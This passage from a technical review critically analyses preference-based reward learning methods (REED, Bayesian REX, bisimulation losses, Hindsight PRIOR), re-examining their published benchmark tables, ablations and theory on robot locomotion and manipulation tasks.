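When the network receives images instead of states, the tenfold claim holds easily on locomotion. REED with 50 labels scores higher than PEBBLE with 1,000 on all three tasks: 0.18 to 0.28 against 0.11 on the walker, 0.53 to 0.56 against 0.47 on the quadruped, and about 0.05 against 0.03 on the cheetah. But PEBBLE barely learns the walker and cheetah tasks from images, so it is easy to beat there, and a REED agent that scores 0.05 on the cheetah has not learned to run either. Metcalf and colleagues write that PEBBLE reaches 36% with 500 labels and contrastive REED reaches 53% with 50. The 53% matches the quadruped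 result in their table, but the table lists 0.23 for PEBBLE on that task, so the text understates REED's lead.

For manipulation from images, the REED paper makes the more modest claim that REED needs a quarter of PEBBLE's labels. The scores on all six tasks support this. With 5,000 labels, both versions of REED equal or exceed PEBBLE with 20,000, for example 0.35 against 0.33 on button press and 0.60 each on opening a drawer.

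### Wrong labels

Metcalf and colleagues describe REED's benefits as especially pronounced when the teacher gives incorrect labels. This could mean that REED performs better than PEBBLE with a faulty teacher, or that errors reduce its performance by less. The first can be true without the second if REED also scores higher when the labels are correct. Each cell in the table below gives the score with the oracle, followed by the score with the mistake teacher, which flips 10% of the labels.

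| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 → 0.22 | 0.66 → 0.44 | 0.62 → 0.44 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 → 0.26 | 0.63 → 0.59 | 0.70 → 0.51 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 → 0.40 | 0.65 → 0.47 | 0.83 → 0.49 |
| Quadruped-walk | 2,000 | 0.94 → 0.55 | 1.3 → 0.47 | 1.3 → 0.70 |
| Button press | 2,500 | 0.37 → 0.21 | collapsed | 0.49 → 0.42 |
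| Button press | 10,000 | 0.66 → 0.47 | collapsed | 0.65 → 0.61 |
| Sweep into | 10,000 | 0.28 → 0.22 | collapsed | 0.47 → 0.30 |

On locomotion tasks with 50 labels, REED with five labels flipped still does better than PEBBLE with all of them correct. But the errors usually lower REED's score more. On the walker, distillation REED loses a third of its score, while PEBBLE loses nothing. PEBBLE's reward function is already poor with 50 correct labels, so five wrong ones can hardly make it worse. The table therefore doesn't show that either method resists label errors better.

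The quadruped results with more labels are a more serious problem for the claim. With the mistake teacher, distillation REED scores 0.47 with 50 labels, 0.59 with 1,000 and 0.47 with 2,000, where PEBBLE scores 0.55. With the oracle, the same increase in labels doubles REED's score. Contrastive REED does better with the mistake teacher, rising from 0.49 to 0.70, but it also gains much less than with perfect labels.

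Next-state prediction does not use the labels, so it can't reveal which are wrong. It could even spread the errors they cause. If the network gives similar features to actions with similar consequences, a wrong label on one segment will also change the rewards of other state-action pairs that lead to similar states. Metcalf and colleagues did not test this explanation.

REED is more robust to the noisy teacher, whose errors fall mostly on nearly equal pairs. With 2,000 labels on the quadruped, PEBBLE drops from 0.94 with the oracle to 0.56 with the noisy teacher, while REED drops from 1.3 to about 1.0. REED's lead is therefore slightly larger with the noisy teacher, which is closer to what Metcalf and colleagues claim. With 50 labels, however, its lead is smaller with the noisy teacher than with the oracle on both the walker and the quadruped.

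The best evidence that REED loses less performance from wrong labels comes from the button press task. With 10,000 labels, flipping 10% of them lowers PEBBLE's score by 0.19 and contrastive REED's by only 0.04. Contrastive REED's drop is smaller at all four label budgets. However, the next experiment casts doubt on whether next-state prediction is the cause.

### How much the changed network contributes

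REED encodes states and actions separately, so its gains might come from its new network rather than from the prediction task. To check, Metcalf and colleagues trained the new network on preference labels alone. They conclude that it generally performs as well as PEBBLE's original network or slightly worse, and so attribute REED's gains to prediction. The scores below, averaged over the six teachers, support this conclusion for locomotion but not for manipulation.

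| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | New network only | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 250 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Quadruped-walk | 250 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Button press | 2,500 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Button press | 20,000 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Sweep into | 2,500 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Sweep into | 20,000 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

On button press with 2,500 labels from the oracle, the new network alone reaches 0.58, compared with 0.37 for PEBBLE and 0.49 for contrastive REED. Across all four label budgets and six teachers on this task, the new network alone beats contrastive REED in 22 of 24 comparisons, ties in one and loses in one. Most of the individual differences could be due to chance, and the comparisons all come from one task. Still, they give no reason to think that next-state prediction improved the reward function here, and it may have made it slightly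 worse.

On sweeping, contrastive REED and the new network alone both average close to 0.37 over all budgets and teachers, while PEBBLE averages 0.31. Next-state prediction again has no visible effect beyond that of the network change.

The smaller loss from wrong labels on button press also appears without next-state prediction. With 10,000 labels, flipping 10% of them lowers the score of the new network alone from 0.70 to 0.66, the same loss of 0.04 as with REED. With 2,500 labels, though, the new network alone loses 0.20 and REED only 0.07, so prediction may give some protection when labels are scarce. This would be worth testing on other tasks.

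For the walker and the quadruped, the control rules out the network change as an explanation at the label budgets it covers, the smallest of which is 250. The control doesn't include the cheetah. So nobody has separated the effects of the two changes at 50 labels, the budget behind the headline results. A reversal between 250 and 50 labels seems unlikely, but the experiment would be easy to run in a simulator.

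Some published rows look like copying errors. The two versions of REED have identical means and standard deviations for all six teachers on the quadruped with 250 labels and on the walker with 1,000 labels. Two separate sets of ten runs are very unlikely to match so exactly, so these rows should count as results for only one version of REED, and it is unclear which. On the walker with 250 labels, the two versions differ, and both perform far better than the new network alone.

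### Whether any extra task would help

Next-state prediction trains the encoder on far more data than the preference labels provide. Another objective that uses all of this data might help just as much, even if it is unrelated to dynamics. Metcalf and colleagues tested one such objective as a control on the three locomotion tasks with image observations. They randomly cropped, resized and jittered each image, and trained the encoder to produce matching features for the original and the altered copy. The control used the same distillation loss and new network as distillation REED, but no actions or next states.

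On the walker, the image task helped much less than REED did. With 50 labels it scored 0.06, the same as PEBBLE, while distillation REED scored 0.18. With 1,000 labels it scored 0.46, compared with 0.11 for PEBBLE and 0.68 for REED. On the quadruped with 500 labels it came closer to REED, scoring 0.68 to REED's 0.71. On the cheetah with 250 labels it scored 0.14, the same as contrastive REED and twice as much as distillation REED. Metcalf and colleagues state that REED does better than the image task at every amount of feedback, which is wrong for this setting, although no method learned to run well from images.

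Averaged over the five budgets, the image task's gain over PEBBLE was about a third of distillation REED's on the walker, 60% on the quadruped and nearly 90% on the cheetah. So a fair part of REED's benefit with images may come from training the encoder on more data, whatever the task.

The remaining part may not come from dynamics either. Matching altered images trains only the state encoder, whereas next-state prediction also trains the action encoder and the large fusion network that combines the two encoders' outputs. The control therefore differs from REED both in its training task and in how much of the reward network it trains. A stricter control would keep all of REED's layers and its loss, but have the network predict the features of the current state instead of the next state. If REED still did better, the most likely reason would be that it learns the consequences of actions.

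The state-based experiments have no equivalent control. Altering images mainly teaches a network to ignore irrelevant visual detail, and a list of joint positions and speeds contains little of that. The evidence that dynamics matter in these experiments is that the new network fails on its own and that two different prediction losses both work on locomotion. The second result shows that the exact loss is not crucial, but it doesn't separate knowledge of dynamics from the general benefit of extra training, because both losses involve the same transitions.

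### A different reinforcement learning algorithm

Metcalf and colleagues also added REED to PrefPPO. PrefPPO learns rewards from preferences in much the same way as PEBBLE, but it trains the policy with PPO, which learns from newly gathered experience instead of reusing old transitions. If better reward features were enough to improve performance, REED should help PrefPPO too.

REED reliably improves PrefPPO only on the quadruped. With 50 labels, it raises the quadruped score, averaged over the six teachers, from 0.56 to 0.80 with distillation and to 0.85 with the contrastive loss. On the walker, the same average is 0.52 without REED and 0.54 or 0.57 with it, depending on the objective. With 200 labels from the oracle, REED lowers the walker score from 0.93 to 0.78 or 0.81, which is more than chance variation would explain. On the cheetah, the differences are small and go in both directions.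 PrefPPO hardly learns the manipulation tasks, scoring below 0.25 with or without REED.

Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to a lack of varied transitions, which makes the encoder overfit. This is plausible for manipulation, but it does not obviously explain the walker, on which PrefPPO learns well. Another possibility is that REED partly compensates for a weakness of PEBBLE. With 50 labels on the walker, plain PrefPPO scores 0.51 and plain PEBBLE only 0.21, so PEBBLE has much more room to improve. The two scores probably use different reference agents, one trained with PPO and the other with soft actor-critic, so they are not strictly comparable.

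### Stability and reuse of the learned reward

Metcalf and colleagues also expected REED to keep reward estimates steadier between updates. They measured this with distillation REED on the walker and the quadruped. For each transition in the replay buffer, they recorded the predicted reward after every reward-network update and computed how much it varied. REED's rewards varied less than PEBBLE's when there were few labels, but with 500 labels there was little difference, and the two methods also performed more similarly.

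This fits the hypothesis, but low variance alone does not make a reward network useful. A network that gave every transition the same reward would be stable but useless. REED's predictions could also vary less over time because they differ less between transitions. The changes over time would then still be large relative to the differences the agent learns from. Dividing the variation over time by the variation between transitions would show whether this is the case.

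The reuse test gives more evidence about the quality of the reward. Metcalf and colleagues froze each learned reward function and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent's reward never changes, so stability can't help it. It also visits states in a different order from the first agent, and may reach some that the first one never did. New agents trained on REED's rewards outperformed those trained on PEBBLE's, so REED's advantage doesn't come only from keeping the reward steady while the first agent learns.

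On the walker, new agents trained on the frozen rewards usually did slightly worse than the original agents, which had learned alongside the reward. This happened with both REED and PEBBLE, and Metcalf and colleagues take it as a sign that both reward functions overfit to the transitions they were trained on. On the quadruped, with more than 200 labels, new agents did better on REED's frozen reward than the original agents. They even learned faster than agents trained on the true reward, which surprised the researchers.

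This helps to explain normalized returns above 1, such as REED's 1.3 on the quadruped with 2,000 labels. The benchmark's reward for the quadruped may be hard to learn from, since RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net also reach 1.10 on this task, and PEBBLE reaches 1.1 with the equal teacher and 2,000 labels. The faster learning may therefore not be due to knowledge of dynamics, even though a reward that already reflects the consequences of an action gives the agent an earlier signal.

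New agents in the reuse test also control the same robot in the same simulator, so the test shows only that a learned reward can serve a second agent when the dynamics are unchanged. These experiments cannot show whether features trained to predict the old dynamics would help or hurt if the robot became heavier or the floor more slippery.

### What holds for locomotion and for manipulation

For locomotion, REED clearly improves on PEBBLE when labels are few. With 50 labels and state observations, both versions of REED score higher than PEBBLE on all three tasks with all six teachers, if the appendix is right about the disputed cell. In the cases the control experiment covers, the new network does not explain the gain, and the learned rewards are still useful for training a new agent. However, the benefit depends on the base algorithm, and its specific link to dynamics is likely but not proven.

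For manipulation from states, the published scores do not show that next-state prediction helps. Without it, the changed network does as well on sweeping and slightly better on button press. The image results are more promising, since REED improves on PEBBLE in all six tasks, but they lack the same control because all of the REED agents and none of the PEBBLE agents used the new network. The fourfold reduction in labels can be attributed only to the two changes together until someone trains the new network on manipulation images without next-state prediction.

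## Other prediction tasks, and which features they keep

Next-state prediction is one way to train a reward network's features without labels. Other tasks have the network identify the action taken between two states, predict the next state in raw form, estimate the time between two states, or reconstruct the current state. Each task makes the features keep some properties of the state and lets them lose others. Whether a task helps reward learning depends on whether the features keep the properties that matter to the teacher.

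### Inputs, targets and losses

φ(s) denotes the features that the encoder computes from a state s, and f is a small network that makes a prediction from them.

| Task | Input | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action between two states | φ(sₜ), φ(sₜ₊₁) | aₜ | −log of the probability that f gives to aₜ |
| Raw next state | φ(sₜ), aₜ | sₜ₊₁ | ‖f(φ(sₜ), aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖² |
| Time between two states | φ(sₜ), φ(sₜ₊ₓ) | x | (f(φ(sₜ), φ(sₜ₊ₓ)) − x)² |
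| Reconstruction | φ(sₜ) | sₜ | ‖f(φ(sₜ)) − sₜ‖², or a cross-entropy for each pixel |

These targets come straight from recorded experience and not from the encoder, so constant features don't solve any of the four tasks.

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, describe what each task encourages a network to learn. A network can often identify the action from only what the agent moves. Predicting the next state also requires information about short-term changes elsewhere, and estimating elapsed time requires some measure of long-term progress. Reconstruction covers everything visible, including irrelevant detail, which *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) identifies as a weakness when the image background contains distractions.

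### Bayesian REX

Two years before REED, Brown and colleagues used these tasks to prepare reward features for five Atari games. Their method, Bayesian REX, learns from ranked demonstrations. Each game had 12 demonstrations by partly trained agents, which gave 66 pairs to compare. The rankings came from the true game score, so the teacher was again a program. Brown and Niekum (2019) had already listed the same four tasks as candidates in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*.

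1. **Pre-train the features.** An encoder turns four consecutive frames into 64 numbers. It trains on a weighted sum of the four self-supervised losses and a ranking loss, which applies the Bradley-Terry model to pairs of demonstrations.
2. **Freeze the encoder.** The reward becomes a weighted sum of the features, w · φ(s), and only the 64 weights in w can still change.
3. **Sample the weights.** A random search proposes small changes to w and accepts or rejects each one according to how well it explains the 66 preferences. The result is a large collection of plausible reward functions instead of a single one.
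4. **Train an agent** on either the average of these reward functions or the most probable one.

With the encoder frozen, the summed features of each demonstration never change, so the third step takes little compute. A laptop could produce 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

The main text gives the raw next state as the target of the forward-prediction task, but the appendix describes a model that predicts the next feature vector and is applied five times in a row, so in practice this task resembles REED's. Most of the tasks use a single layer on top of the features, for the same reason that REED uses a linear predictor.

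Brown and colleagues compared three ways of pre-training the encoder. Each cell in the table gives two game scores, first for an agent trained on the average reward and then for an agent trained on the most probable reward.

| Game | Best demonstration | Ranking loss only | Self-supervised tasks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,817 / 4,276 | 180 / 144 | 5,505 / 5,870 |
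| Breakout | 32 | 390 / 410 | 360 / 367 | 391 / 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 473 / 479 | 0 / 0 | 488 / 135 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 675 / 671 | 674 / 683 | 735 / 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,482 / 1,396 | 391 / 396 | 1,119 / 961 |

(The published ablation swaps the two scores in the last column. The order here follows the main results, and separate evaluations of Enduro and Space Invaders in the appendix agree with it.)

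The self-supervised tasks alone are unreliable. They work on Breakout and Seaquest, but on Enduro the agent scores nothing, and on Beam Rider it does far worse than the best demonstration. Enduro rewards the agent for passing cars. A weighted sum of the frozen features apparently could not capture this, although the ranking loss produced suitable features from the same demonstrations.

Adding the self-supervised tasks to the ranking loss has mixed effects. Brown and colleagues report an improvement on three of five games. With the average reward, the combination scores higher on four games, but only the gain on Beam Rider is large, and the score on Space Invaders falls by a quarter. With the most probable reward, it scores higher only on Beam Rider. Each score is an average over 30 plays of a game, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the whole procedure were repeated.

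The comparison doesn't remove the tasks one at a time, so it can't show which of the four helped on Beam Rider or hurt on Space Invaders. It also doesn't test whether extra unlabelled experience helps, because the self-supervised tasks used the same 12 demonstrations as the ranking loss.

### Bisimulation

The tasks so far ignore rewards. Bisimulation uses them to decide which states should have similar features. Two states are close if they give similar rewards and lead to states that are themselves close. *Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the distance between states s and u as

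d(s, u) = maxₐ [(1 − c) |r(s, a) − r(u, a)| + c W(s, u, a)]

where c is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of the future. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states after action a. It measures the least cost of turning one distribution into the other, when moving probability from one state to another costs the distance d between them. The definition is therefore recursive.

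To train an encoder, one can sample pairs of states and make the distance between their features match this quantity:

L = (‖φ(s) − φ(u)‖ − d̂(s, u))²

Here d̂ estimates the right-hand side above from rewards, a learned transition model and the current features. Practical versions usually drop the maximum and compare only the actions the agent took.

In preference-based learning, r has to come from the reward network. If that network wrongly gives two states the same reward, the bisimulation loss may pull their features together and make the mistake harder to correct. Verma and Metcalf tested a bisimulation loss in an ablation of Hindsight PRIOR, the method discussed in the next section.

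Next-state prediction is closely related to bisimulation. Ni and colleagues show that features which predict both the expected reward and their own next value satisfy the conditions for a bisimulation. They also prove that an encoder trained in ordinary reinforcement learning automatically predicts the expected reward if it predicts its next features and supports the optimal Q-function, because the reward is then the current step's Q-value minus the discounted best Q-value of the next step. REED's prediction phase has nothing comparable to tie its features to reward.

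### What self-prediction preserves

If the features have limited room, which properties does next-state prediction keep? Tang and colleagues answer this for an environment with finitely many states and a fixed policy. Let P be the matrix whose entry Pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and let Φ be the matrix whose row i holds the k features of state i. A linear predictor estimates the next state's features, and training minimises the squared error with a stop-gradient on the target. The theorem assumes that

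- P is symmetric, so a move from i to j is as likely as a move from j to i;
- the columns of Φ start with length 1 and at right angles to each other;
- training samples every state equally often;
- the predictor is always the best one for the current features, which change continuously along the gradient.

Under these assumptions, the quantity

J(Φ) = trace[(ΦᵀPΦ)ᵀ(ΦᵀPΦ)]

never decreases during training. It is largest when the columns of Φ span the k eigenvectors of P with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. An eigenvector here is a property of the state, expressed as one number per state, whose expected value after one step is λ times its current value. The eigenvalue λ measures how predictable the property is, so training moves the features towards the most predictable properties.

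The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches this maximum. Tang and colleagues give a two-state example in which training stops elsewhere. When P isn't symmetric, J can even decrease. Robot tasks violate the symmetry assumption, since a walker falls over more easily than it gets up.

*A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to predictors that receive the action, as REED's does. It also assumes that the agent chooses all actions equally often and that the transition matrices of the individual actions are symmetric and share their eigenvectors. Training then favours the properties with the largest λ² averaged over actions. This average equals the square of the mean eigenvalue plus the variance of the eigenvalue across actions, so properties rank higher if they respond differently to different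 actions.

Suppose, for example, that one action flips a switch and the other leaves it alone, so the switch's eigenvalue is −1 under the first action and 1 under the second. The average eigenvalue is 0, so the switch is completely unpredictable without the action, but it is perfectly predictable with the action, and the average of λ² is 1. In experiments by Khetarpal and colleagues, the version with actions did better on three of four grid-world tasks and two of three classic control tasks, and about equally well on the others.

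### A slow bit and a random bit

Suppose a state consists of two bits, each equal to 1 or −1, and the agent influences neither. The first, the slow bit, flips with probability 0.05 per step. Its expected next value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 times its current value, so its eigenvalue is 0.9. A fair coin flip sets the second, the random bit, at every step. Its expected next value is always 0, so its eigenvalue is 0. The person comparing segments cares only about the random bit.

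There are four possible states, and the transition matrix meets the symmetry assumption. Its eigenvalues are 1 for a constant, 0.9 for the slow bit, and 0 for both the random bit and the product of the two bits. If the representation has room for two features, keeping the constant and the slow bit gives J = 1² + 0.9² = 1.81, while keeping the constant and the random bit gives only 1. The best predictive representation therefore drops the random bit, which is the only property the person cares about.

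The constant takes one of the two places even though it doesn't distinguish between states. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *R2R2*, argue that it still carries global information about the dynamics, and that subtracting the average from the features, a common step in image learning, would remove the constant.

A third feature would not reliably keep the random bit, because the random bit and the product of the two bits contribute equally little to J, so training could keep either one or any mixture of them. Keeping everything takes four features. Predicting further ahead doesn't help either. Over five steps, the slow bit's eigenvalue falls to 0.9⁵ = 0.59, but the random bit's stays at 0. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) extends the theory to predictions over a range of future steps under the same assumptions, but the longer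 range does not help keep a bit that no earlier state can predict.

The next table adds the switch from the previous example, with an agent that acts at random. "Yes" means that having the bit in the features can reduce the task's error.

| Task | Slow bit | Random bit | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next features, given the action | Yes | No | Yes |
| Raw next state, given the action | Yes | No | Yes |
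| Action between two states | No | No | Yes |
| Time between two states | Yes | No | No |
| Reconstruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bisimulation, if the reward is the random bit | No | Yes | No |

Like REED's loss, predicting the raw next state doesn't train the network to keep the random bit, because the bit's current value doesn't help predict its next one. Bisimulation keeps exactly the right bit, but only if the reward is correct. If the reward network mistakenly bases its reward on the slow bit, two states that differ only in the random bit have a bisimulation distance of 0, and the loss pushes them toward the same representation.

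Losing the random bit does no harm if the reward is just the value of a bit that the agent can't influence, because every policy then earns the same. But suppose the bit is a light, and the person wants the agent to press a button when it is green and not when it is red. Pressing earns 1 on green and −1 on red, and not pressing earns 0. An agent that knows the rule earns 0.5 per step on average. A reward network without the light in its features predicts the average reward for pressing, which is 0, whatever the color, so an agent trained on it can't learn the rule.

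### When labels can repair the loss

If the encoder is frozen and its features don't contain the random bit, no number of labels can help, because states that differ only in that bit always receive the same reward. Bayesian REX with only self-supervised pre-training can have this problem, which may explain its score of zero on Enduro. In REED, the labels probably train the encoder too, so they can restore a missing property. REED's 20-number state encoding for the walker can also hold some properties that prediction doesn't need.

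The number of labels a repair takes depends on how many alternatives they have to rule out. Suppose the teacher cares about one of 1,000 possible bits and never makes a mistake. Each comparison has two possible answers, so even an ideal learner needs at least log₂ 1,000, or about 10, labels to identify the right bit. If the teacher flips 10% of the labels, each one carries about 0.53 bits of information, and the minimum rises to about 19. A learner that doesn't know only one bit matters has to estimate a weight for each, and may need hundreds of labels or more.

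With very few labels, a predictable but irrelevant property may explain the preferences by accident. Suppose the features contain 20 unrelated slow bits, each equally likely to agree or disagree with any given label. The chance that at least one bit matches all of the first five labels, either as something to reward or as something to penalise, is 1 − (15/16)²⁰, or about 72%. After ten labels it is about 4%. With a budget of 50 labels, REED's first session has only five. The loss may then already be low, so training does little to make the encoder recover the missing bit until later labels contradict the accidental match.

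One well-chosen comparison can improve a learned reward more than many random ones. In Seaquest, Brown and colleagues found that their learned reward predicted a return of 2,472 for an agent that did nothing and scored no points, but only 56 for a competent agent. After they added one ranked demonstration of doing nothing, the predictions fell to −322 for the idle agent and 3 for the competent one. The encoder stayed frozen, so only the weights on its features changed. This worked because the features already distinguished the two kinds of behaviour.

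Changing the network can also reduce the need to repair the encoder. Song and colleagues feed the raw state to the policy and Q-function alongside the predictive features, to preserve details that the encoder may lose. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) places an extra layer between the shared features and the self-prediction loss, so the loss constrains the features less directly. A reward network could use either design. With the raw state as an extra input, it could learn from the preference labels to use the random bit without first undoing what the prediction task had done to the encoder.

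### Evidence that prediction can help, do nothing or hurt

Most of the recent evidence comes from agents that receive true rewards, which are far more plentiful than preference labels. This evidence shows when a prediction task produces useful features, but not how large the effect would be in a reward network.

Prediction often helps on simulated robots. Ni and colleagues found that predicting the next features made learning much faster on three of four tasks. Song and colleagues added this kind of prediction to SimbaV2, a leading algorithm that had none, and improved its results. They also found that heavy reuse of old data can make the predictive features overfit. Their correction for this overfitting raised the score of another algorithm, TD7, by about 22% with 20 updates per environment step.

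The best prediction task depends on the environment. When Ni and colleagues added 16 to 256 dimensions of random noise to the state, agents that predicted the raw next state deteriorated faster than agents that predicted features, and agents with no prediction task did worst. In 20 grid-world tasks that gave a reward only on success, agents that predicted the raw observation did best, followed by those that predicted features and then those with no prediction task.

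These grid-world tests are also relevant to REED's separate training phases. Ni and colleagues either trained the encoder on prediction and the Q-function at the same time, or first trained it to predict rewards and next features and then froze it. Joint training did as well or better, with a clear advantage when the target was the next features. This indirectly supports testing a combined loss in REED.

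Random noise may be easier for world models to handle than predictable distractions. *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) tested world models on images with complex backgrounds that were predictable but useless for the task, and found these harder to cope with than unlearnable noise. The two-bit example suggests that this is because keeping noise doesn't help a representation predict, whereas keeping a predictable background does, and leaves less capacity for the features the task needs.

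Including rewards in the prediction targets is one way to direct the features towards the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) used an evolutionary search over 7.5 × 10²⁰ possible losses. The winning loss trained the network to predict two rewards and two later states from one state and three actions. On the cheetah task with images, an agent trained with this loss scored 613 after 500,000 steps, compared with 518 for CURL, an established method that compares altered images. A preference-based version would have to predict the reward network's own outputs, which is circular in the same way as bisimulation.

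*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that self-prediction was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. It suggests that self-prediction helps the network retain information when the reward signal is uninformative. If that is right, reward networks with few labels should benefit, but the benefit should shrink as labels accumulate, as REED's did on the walker and cheetah.

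*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) reports a more controlled test. Agents had to track a hidden state, such as the remainder of a binary number after division by 5, and were rewarded only at the end. The true state was known, so Allchin could use a simple classifier to check whether the agent's features contained it. On two easier tasks, predicting the current input symbol did not help and sometimes lowered the reward.

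Prediction became useful when the observations revealed something about the state. On the division-by-5 task, Allchin added an extra symbol that identified the state 10% of the time and was random otherwise. The classifier beat the best constant guess by 0.38 without a prediction task, and by 0.47 when the agent also had to predict the extra symbol. The reward rose only from 0.90 to 0.93 on episodes of familiar length but from 0.61 to 0.80 on much longer ones, so testing only on familiar lengths would have missed most of the benefit.

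## Using a world model's attention to divide credit among steps

Hindsight PRIOR directly addresses the problem of finding which step of a segment led to the label, which better features do not solve. Verma and Metcalf keep PEBBLE's training loop and a standard reward network, and add a loss that divides each segment's predicted return among its steps. The shares come from a world model, a separate network that learns to predict future states from past states and actions. A step gets a large share if it has a large attention weight in the world model's prediction of what comes next.

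The method assumes that people judge a clip by a small number of its steps, and that these are the steps that best predict how the clip continues. Verma and Metcalf support the first assumption by citing psychological research on selective attention. The second is their own hypothesis, and most of the doubts about the method concern it.

### From attention weights to reward targets

Verma and Metcalf adapt a world model that Robine, Höftmann and colleagues built for Atari games in *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (2023). It is a transformer, a type of network that processes a sequence through several layers. In each layer, every position combines information from itself and earlier positions, using non-negative attention weights that sum to 1. A weight of 0.7 on a position means its information makes up 70% of the mixture.

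The Atari version predicts the next state in compressed form, the reward, and a discount factor that indicates whether the episode continues. Verma and Metcalf remove the reward and discount outputs, because the reward function is still changing while the world model trains. They also remove past rewards from the input. An encoder turns the robot's state into 32 numbers instead of compressing an image.

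1. **Train the encoder.** During the exploration phase, before the first query, the encoder learns to compress states so that a decoder can reconstruct them. Its weights then stay fixed.
2. **Train the dynamics model.** The transformer learns to predict the next compressed state from the preceding states and actions. It trains on the agent's replay buffer and updates every 2,000 steps, so it needs no labels and no extra interaction with the environment.
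3. **Extract the weights.** For each labelled segment, Verma and Metcalf feed the steps into the transformer one at a time. When it predicts the state that follows the last step, they record its attention weights on every earlier state and action. Adding the weights of a step's state and action and averaging over layers gives that step's importance, αₜ.
4. **Compute the targets.** The reward network computes the segment's predicted return G, and the target for each step is αₜG.
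5. **Train the reward network.** For a segment of T steps, the total loss is

L = L_preference + λ · (1/T) Σₜ (r̂(sₜ, aₜ) − αₜG)²

where L_preference is the usual cross-entropy loss on the labels and λ sets the influence of the added term.

The published formula averages over layers but does not specify how to combine the several sets of weights, called heads, that each layer computes. Information about dynamics reaches the reward network only as one weight per step, not through the world model's features or predictions.

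### What the added loss does to the rewards

Suppose the network assigns rewards of (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) to a three-step segment, and the attention weights are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The predicted return is 0.6, so the targets are (0.42, 0.12, 0.06). These also sum to 0.6, so moving to them would not change any predicted preference for this segment. The added loss therefore favours some reward functions over others that fit the label equally well. In the drawer example, attention weights of (0.6, 0.4) for gripping and pulling would make the loss favour rewards of (0.6, 0.4).

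The added loss is zero whenever the rewards are proportional to the weights. In the three-step example, rewards of (0.7c, 0.2c, 0.1c) give zero loss for any number c, including zero and negative numbers. The loss therefore determines only the proportions, and the labels must determine the size and sign of the return.

Attention weights are never negative, so every target has the same sign as the predicted return, even when a segment contains both good and bad steps. Suppose a robot briefly drops an object in the second of three steps, and the rewards are (0.5, −0.3, 0.4), which sum to a return of 0.6. If dropping the object strongly affects what happens next, the weights might be (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The targets would then be (0.12, 0.36, 0.12), with the highest going to the worst step. Comparisons with segments in which the robot keeps hold of the object can counteract this, but the added loss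 makes that harder. The locomotion benchmarks hardly test this weakness, because their true reward is never negative at any step.

The sign of the return is also partly arbitrary. Subtracting 0.4 from every reward leaves all preference probabilities for equally long segments unchanged. In the first example, the rewards become (−0.2, −0.2, −0.2), the return is −0.6 and the targets are (−0.42, −0.12, −0.06). The step with the most attention now has the lowest target instead of the highest. Two networks that fit the labels equally well can therefore get targets that rank the steps in opposite orders, because their rewards differ by a constant that does not affect the preference loss.

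Giving every step a reward of zero also eliminates the added loss, because the return and all the targets are then zero. This solution always exists, but a nonzero one may not. The same state and action can appear near the end of one labelled segment and at the start of another, with different weights, so there may be no single reward that matches both targets. When Verma and Metcalf made λ so large that the added loss dominated, the agent learned nothing useful. They conclude that focusing the reward on important steps is not enough without preferences, which is consistent with the existence of the all-zero solution.

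The failure does not prove that the rewards shrank to zero, because whether they shrink depends on how training handles the targets. If training treats the targets as fixed at each update, and the three rewards in the example can change independently, the rewards move to (0.42, 0.12, 0.06) and the return stays at 0.6. If gradients also pass through G, the return falls to 0.37, because shrinking the rewards also brings them closer to their targets. Verma and Metcalf do not specify which version they use. In either case, a very large λ outweighs the labels.

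They set λ to 1,000 on Meta-World and 5 on locomotion to bring the two losses to a similar scale. A preference prediction of 0.5 gives a preference loss of 0.69. The added loss reaches the same value when the typical gap between a reward and its target is 0.026 with λ at 1,000, or 0.37 with λ at 5. The rewards on Meta-World therefore have to follow the attention weights closely or stay small. If the outputs are bounded between −1 and 1, as in PEBBLE, large returns can also produce unreachable targets. For example, a 50-step segment with an average reward of 0.5 has a return of 25, so any step with more than 4% of the attention has a target above 1.

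### The symbol-guided version of 2022

An earlier version of the method, in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022), avoided the problem with the arbitrary constant. It used a transformer with one attention layer and one head. Instead of dividing the predicted return, it applied a softmax to the rewards, which turns them into positive shares that sum to 1. The added loss was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, between these shares and the attention weights. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the softmax, so the step with the most attention always gets the highest target. This is a drawback when that step is a serious mistake.

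A second loss partly guarded against such errors. Verma and Metcalf trained another network to predict the teacher's choice from both segments together, and measured how sensitive its prediction was to each step. They made the rejected segment's sensitivities negative, then pushed each step's reward towards its sensitivity. One purpose was to avoid crediting steps in a segment that the teacher preferred only because something went wrong in the other one. Hindsight PRIOR drops this loss, so its attention weights don't depend on the comparison between the two segments.

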